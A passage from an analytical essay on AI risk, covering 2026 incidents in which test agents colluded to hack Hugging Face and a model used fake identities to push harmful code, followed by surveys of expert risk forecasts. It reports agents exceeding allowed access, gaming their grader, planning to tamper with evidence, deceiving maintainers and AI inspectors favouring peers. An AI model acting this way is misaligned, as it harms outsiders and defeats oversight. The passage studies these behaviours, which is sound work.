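Hiring studies find something similar. In simulations in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model that judged them were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. If 10% of the second group were shortlisted, about 12–16% of the first would be. Some models also favoured their own writing over another AI's, but others showed no consistent preference. Two simple changes to the screening process reduced the bias substantially. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*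 (2026) finds that AI evaluations also depend on which AI wrote the application, regardless of the candidate's quality.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tests how language models rate résumés that express different attitudes to AI. Most of the models marked down sceptical applicants, even though those applicants wrote politely and professionally about verification, accountability and human oversight. Expressing trust in AI didn't always help applicants, and with some models they did worse than neutral ones. A company that left its hiring to a model that marks down sceptics could end up with few employees inclined to check its AIs, without anyone having decided that it should.

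### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models' hacking skills on software security problems. It started tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task in many steps, and meant to keep them separate from one another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

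About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents were trying to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its problems have no solution of the intended kind. The agents soon found another way to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated judge would read the records of their work and disqualify them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this judge worked. OpenAI hadn't set up such a judge, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

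According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. To them, Hugging Face was a place that might hold something useful, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they were hostile to it. Pessimists expect an indifferent AI to see people's property in the same way.

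The incident also bears on Gallow's doubt that AIs with arbitrary goals would gather resources. The agents were only trying to pass a test, but they sought wider internet access, control over shared computers and help from other agents. This suggests that training can produce agents that gather resources to achieve a very small goal. It doesn't contradict Gallow's theorem, which is about random goals, because OpenAI had trained these agents to get results.

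The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that the main one was for internal research only. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

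METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the agreement excluded some important questions, including whether the agents would have done anything more harmful and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum thread about the report, a commenter calls these terms extremely restrictive and argues for the kind of access investigators get after a plane crash.

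### Why copies of one model are a hard case

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of OpenAI's research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. AIs can be relied on to expose one another's misdeeds only if at least some of them decide differently from the others. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The forum thread quotes the reasoning of one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

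Copies may also cooperate more easily than strangers would. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context. METR suggests they already shared that context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

The 90% figure probably overstates how willing a typical copy would be. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 took part in the forbidden conversation. Some of the others may never have found the message board, but some may have found it and left it alone. The 533 had already stayed with a group devoted largely to cheating, so it isn't surprising that most took the next step.

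The incident provides little evidence about how rival AIs with conflicting aims would behave. The agents all had the same kind of goal, and none lost anything when another passed its test. They came from one company, and one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour. Two AIs competing for the same mine would have much more reason to report or fight each other.

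But AIs from different companies may be less independent than they look. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, probably because companies train them on much of the same data. The shared preference for AI writing also suggests less independence.

METR's investigation was also a small test of whether AIs can check one another. The agents had written far more than people could read in the time available, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a harmful change under an innocent description, and the first AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was malicious. A second AI reviewer then thought the first might have been too severe. METR didn't catch any reviewer lying but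 couldn't rule it out.

This shows that AI inspectors can be biased toward the AIs they inspect, and that people may be unable to check the inspectors' work thoroughly. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in that time without the AI inspectors. This case isn't a fair test of Brin's proposal, which relies on separate AIs that compete for rewards.

### How the agents treated each other

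Some of the agents at OpenAI were more powerful than others because they had a much larger computing budget left. One agent with a very large budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments that would teach the group something but probably ruin their own chance of passing.

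Recruiters sometimes pressed agents hard to sacrifice themselves. One reminded an agent that it could no longer score, while its sacrifice would save hundreds of others. It's hard to say whether this was exploitation. The volunteers shared the group's aim and often had little to lose, and agents also warned newcomers to avoid information that would spoil their chances. But the stronger agents valued the weaker ones partly because the group could sacrifice them with little loss.

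The agent that had first suggested one kind of experiment let others go first. It then decided that its extra findings were not worth the risk of failing its own task. Because nobody could make it keep to the plan, it was able to cancel the experiment minutes before it was due to finish.

METR also found a few trades. For example, one agent offered to watch over another's work if the other did the same, so that the work would survive if either crashed. Salib and Goldstein's model would predict trades like this, in which each side has something the other needs. We can learn little from such trades about how an agent would treat one that had nothing to offer.

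Because the agents shared equipment, they had to make rules. An agent could claim a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared and the agent that owned it went silent. Another agent looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, and replaced the file after nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, got none, and went ahead. After some agents impersonated others by accident, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

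Meanwhile, the agents were ignoring the rules people had given them. Their instructions clearly allowed only one way of solving each problem, and they put enormous effort into getting around this. One agent that had obtained login details for an outside computing service noted that nothing on the message board forbade using them elsewhere, and concluded that it could try them to see what they gave access to. This supports Hanson's case for a shared law. The agents treated their own rules as binding at least some of the time, because they needed them to work together, but treated the human rules mostly as an obstacle to passing.

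Keeping a bargain also depends on patience. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums one to sixty months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a payment n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its face value. If k is 1, $150 next month is worth $75 today, so an agent that discounts this way would take $100 now instead. But $100 in 12 months is worth about $7.70 today and $150 in 13 months is worth about $10.70, so the agent plans to wait for the $150. When the twelfth month arrives, the $150 is again worth only $75, so the agent abandons that plan and takes the $100.

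Thompson's patient ruler discounts the future at a constant rate, so it never reverses a plan just because the date has come closer. A ruler that discounts hyperbolically could sincerely plan to let people keep their property next year, then take it when next year came. However, GPT-4o had no money at stake and may only have been imitating people, who often discount the future hyperbolically.

### The UK test

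The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI systems, had a similar problem later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
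|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project by inventing several identities and using them to press the person in charge to approve it. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The person in charge refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left.

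AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off filters against misuse. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed to succeed. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

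Mythos 5 differed greatly from the other models, which suggests that this behaviour isn't inevitable in capable AIs, although 10 runs under unusual conditions are too few for precise rates. On the day AISI published its findings, a second tester reported similar incidents. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), some of the attempts in the two reports succeeded.

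### How far this carries to a superintelligence

The agents at OpenAI could break into a technology company, but they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. A superintelligence probably wouldn't make that mistake, so some of the harm in these incidents might disappear as AIs improve. But the agents also overwrote each other's work and confused each other's names. More capable agents would make fewer of these mistakes, so they would be better at acting together against people if they had a reason to.

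Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's political preferences to match those of a simulated assembly of citizens, and the change carried over to new situations. So developers have some control over what today's models say they value. But if Byrnes is right that imitation can't produce a superintelligence, we can learn little about what a superintelligence would want from the preferences of today's models. In that case, the two incidents are more relevant than the preference surveys, because the agents involved were searching hard for anything that would work.

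People were also able to intervene in both incidents. Hugging Face cut off access, and AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of the alarm. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Another reason not to rely on good test results is that agents showed an interest in what their judge could see. In at least 20% of the records METR studied, the agent showed a clear interest in tampering with the evidence of what it had done. In the cases METR saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated judge, not the human staff.

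The incidents show that AIs can cooperate in large numbers without being told to, and that they can harm outsiders without hostility, but they do not show how likely a superintelligence would be to do the same. All these agents ran on computers that people owned, and only as long as people let them, so none was in the position of an AI that no longer needed people. A laboratory could simulate an economy in which people were useless to the AIs, but an AI that recognised the simulation might spare the simulated people only because it thought someone was watching.

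## What surveys and forecasts say

Researchers have asked informed people how they expect advanced AI to turn out for humanity. Individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost zero to 99%. The estimates vary partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering questions with different outcomes, time periods and assumptions.

### AI researchers in 2023 and 2024

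The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. In total, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted.

Survey respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is close to assuming superintelligence. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. Among those who leaned optimistic, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance,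 and among those who leaned pessimistic, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
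| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the third row can't be more likely than the one in the second. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. That difference may mean little, because many people answer in round numbers and a small shift in their answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

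The averages are harder to reconcile. The mean answer was 9% in the first row, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the second. Someone could consistently give a higher answer to the second question if they expected much of the harm to come from weaker AIs, or if they didn't think disempowerment was extremely bad. More likely, many respondents were guessing afresh each time.

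AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, about 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

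Opinion probably changed little even though the median doubled. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, so a shift of only about one researcher in twenty-five was enough to double the median. Opinion also remained widely spread. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

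When AI Impacts asked researchers which scenarios deserve concern over the next thirty years, AI systems with the wrong goals ranked low. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of powerful AIs with badly set goals. In 2023, 47% thought automation leaving most people economically powerless deserved that level of concern. These ratings combine severity with likelihood, so they don't show that researchers consider misaligned AI harmless.

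All these answers predate the incidents of summer 2026. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In December 2024, only 34% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34% had preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so the size of any shift is unclear.

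### Experts against superforecasters

Few AI researchers have practised forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together experts on various global dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

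Superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2100 at about 2%, and AI experts put it at 12%. Both groups thought a catastrophe with survivors was much more likely than extinction.

In a follow-up study published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 participants to find out why such people disagree. The worried ones, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks discussing each other's arguments and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither changed its estimate much. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only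 about one percentage point.

The sceptics' and the worried group's forecasts were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a broader set of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that period. So the sceptics didn't think a future with advanced AI was safe, but mostly expected the danger to take longer to arrive. This difference in timing matters a great deal for policy this decade, but much less for how people would fare once superintelligence existed.

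### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives the answers without any assumption about progress.

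| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The panel's 10% figure is therefore the closest the panel came to forecasting what happens after superintelligence, though it also reflects how suddenly such AI would arrive. Forecasters thought faster progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt.

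The 10% figure covers only deaths, so a world in which everyone lived comfortably on support that AIs could withdraw would count as free of catastrophe. The figure also includes deaths that people cause with AI's help. Panelists mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as AIs turning on humanity, and one thought that the most plausible routes involved human decisions. Some of the 10% therefore reflects the risk of war and terrorism, and is weak evidence about whether superintelligences would leave people their land.

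The panel did consider one way people could lose influence. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

Most of the panel still expects AI to do more good than harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. A later round, in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, links rapid progress to a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Someone can, without contradiction, think that AI will probably lengthen lives and also give it a one-in-ten chance of killing hundreds of millions of people.

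### How one set of beliefs gives many numbers

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2100. If it does, she thinks there is a 40% chance that misaligned AIs will take control permanently. If they take control, she accepts Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance that everyone dies, and thinks there is a 50% chance that at least a tenth of people die. To keep the arithmetic simple, she ignores every other way AI could do harm.

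| What Maria is asked about | By 2100 | Given superintelligence | Given that AI takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 6% | 10% | 25% |
| At least a tenth of people die | 12% | 20% | 50% |
| Humans permanently lose control | 24% | 40% | 100% |

The top left figure is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25. Maria could truthfully tell one interviewer that her probability of doom is 6% and another that it is 40%, without changing her mind.

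The middle column shows estimates of how safe a world after superintelligence would be, but most published estimates belong in the first column. To convert one, we need to know how likely the forecaster thinks superintelligence is. For example, someone might put the chance of human extinction this century at 2%. If she also thinks that superintelligence has only a 20% chance of arriving, and that nothing weaker could kill everyone, her estimate implies a 10% chance of extinction once it arrives. Readers of Hanania's article made a similar point. Some low estimates probably assume that AI never becomes superhuman, or that governments restrict it.

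### What individuals say

Individual estimates are easier to interpret when people state their assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Someone could fully accept that conditional claim and still put the overall chance of extinction at 5%, if she was confident that governments would prevent anyone from building it.

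In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. His figure is about future systems and already allows for the chance that they won't arrive in time. If he thought that only superintelligence could kill everyone, and that it had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, his figure would imply a more than 20% chance of extinction once it arrived.

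Small changes in wording can alter such a claim. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's period as ten years, but its summary says "this decade", which would leave only about four.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano also thought an AI might well care slightly about people, which is compatible with his warning because AIs that took control might still let most people live.

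Expert estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe range from 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Without knowing their assumptions, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from disagreement about what superintelligence would do and how much from disagreement about whether anyone will build it.

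### Who answers, and what they think the question means

The people most willing to talk about AI risk are often the most worried. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5% before the discussion began, about three times the researchers' mean. Irving's even odds of extinction also appear in a series of interviews with current and former AI company staff. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers say their sample isn't representative, because they recruited through their own contacts and safety researchers are overrepresented.

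AI Impacts did more to avoid this problem. Its invitation didn't mention risk, it paid participants, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that a few activists didn't produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had given the subject little thought.

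The AI Impacts sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. That could matter, because Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. Interviewees most often raised worries about concentrated power and AI progress made in secret, which fits the argument that a few people might rule everyone else through obedient AIs.

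The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of existential risk from AI. In one experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those of people who hadn't. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were so easily swayed, since anyone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally have written 0% or 1% than 5%. But nobody knows which way of asking produces more accurate estimates.

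Another problem is that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers outcomes of differing severity. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the probability is for extinction, and some respondents' comments suggest the share is low. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of this question. The wording includes disempowerment, which a question about deaths would miss, but newspapers tend to shorten it to "extinction".

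"Catastrophe" is an even broader term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses it for more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an event that killed nobody could qualify. MIT Sloan reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of reaching that level on current trends.

In an early report on its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute wrongly presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who answered 23% could have been certain that most of the panel would not call progress rapid. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

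### What the forecasters are experts in

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years. No one has a record of predicting what happens to a species after it builds something more intelligent than itself. Human survival until 2100 won't show whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate of extinction risk, because both implied that survival was very likely.

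Shorter-term forecasts can be checked, and some suggest that experts underestimate how fast AI will improve. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed. If experts do underestimate the speed of progress, their forecasts for the rapid scenario deserve more attention than their forecasts that don't assume a scenario. But that wouldn't show that they are also wrong about how AIs would treat people.

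That second question depends largely on subjects that AI researchers don't study, such as whether AIs would keep trading with people, whether property would survive a shift in power, and when rivals fight. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in non-technical matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on an earlier round, lists 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers among 277 experts. But they too have studied only economies and wars in which every side was human. A machine-learning researcher who answers "10%" has combined a judgment about how training shapes an AI's goals, which she may understand better than almost anyone, with a guess about whether the AI would respect people's property.
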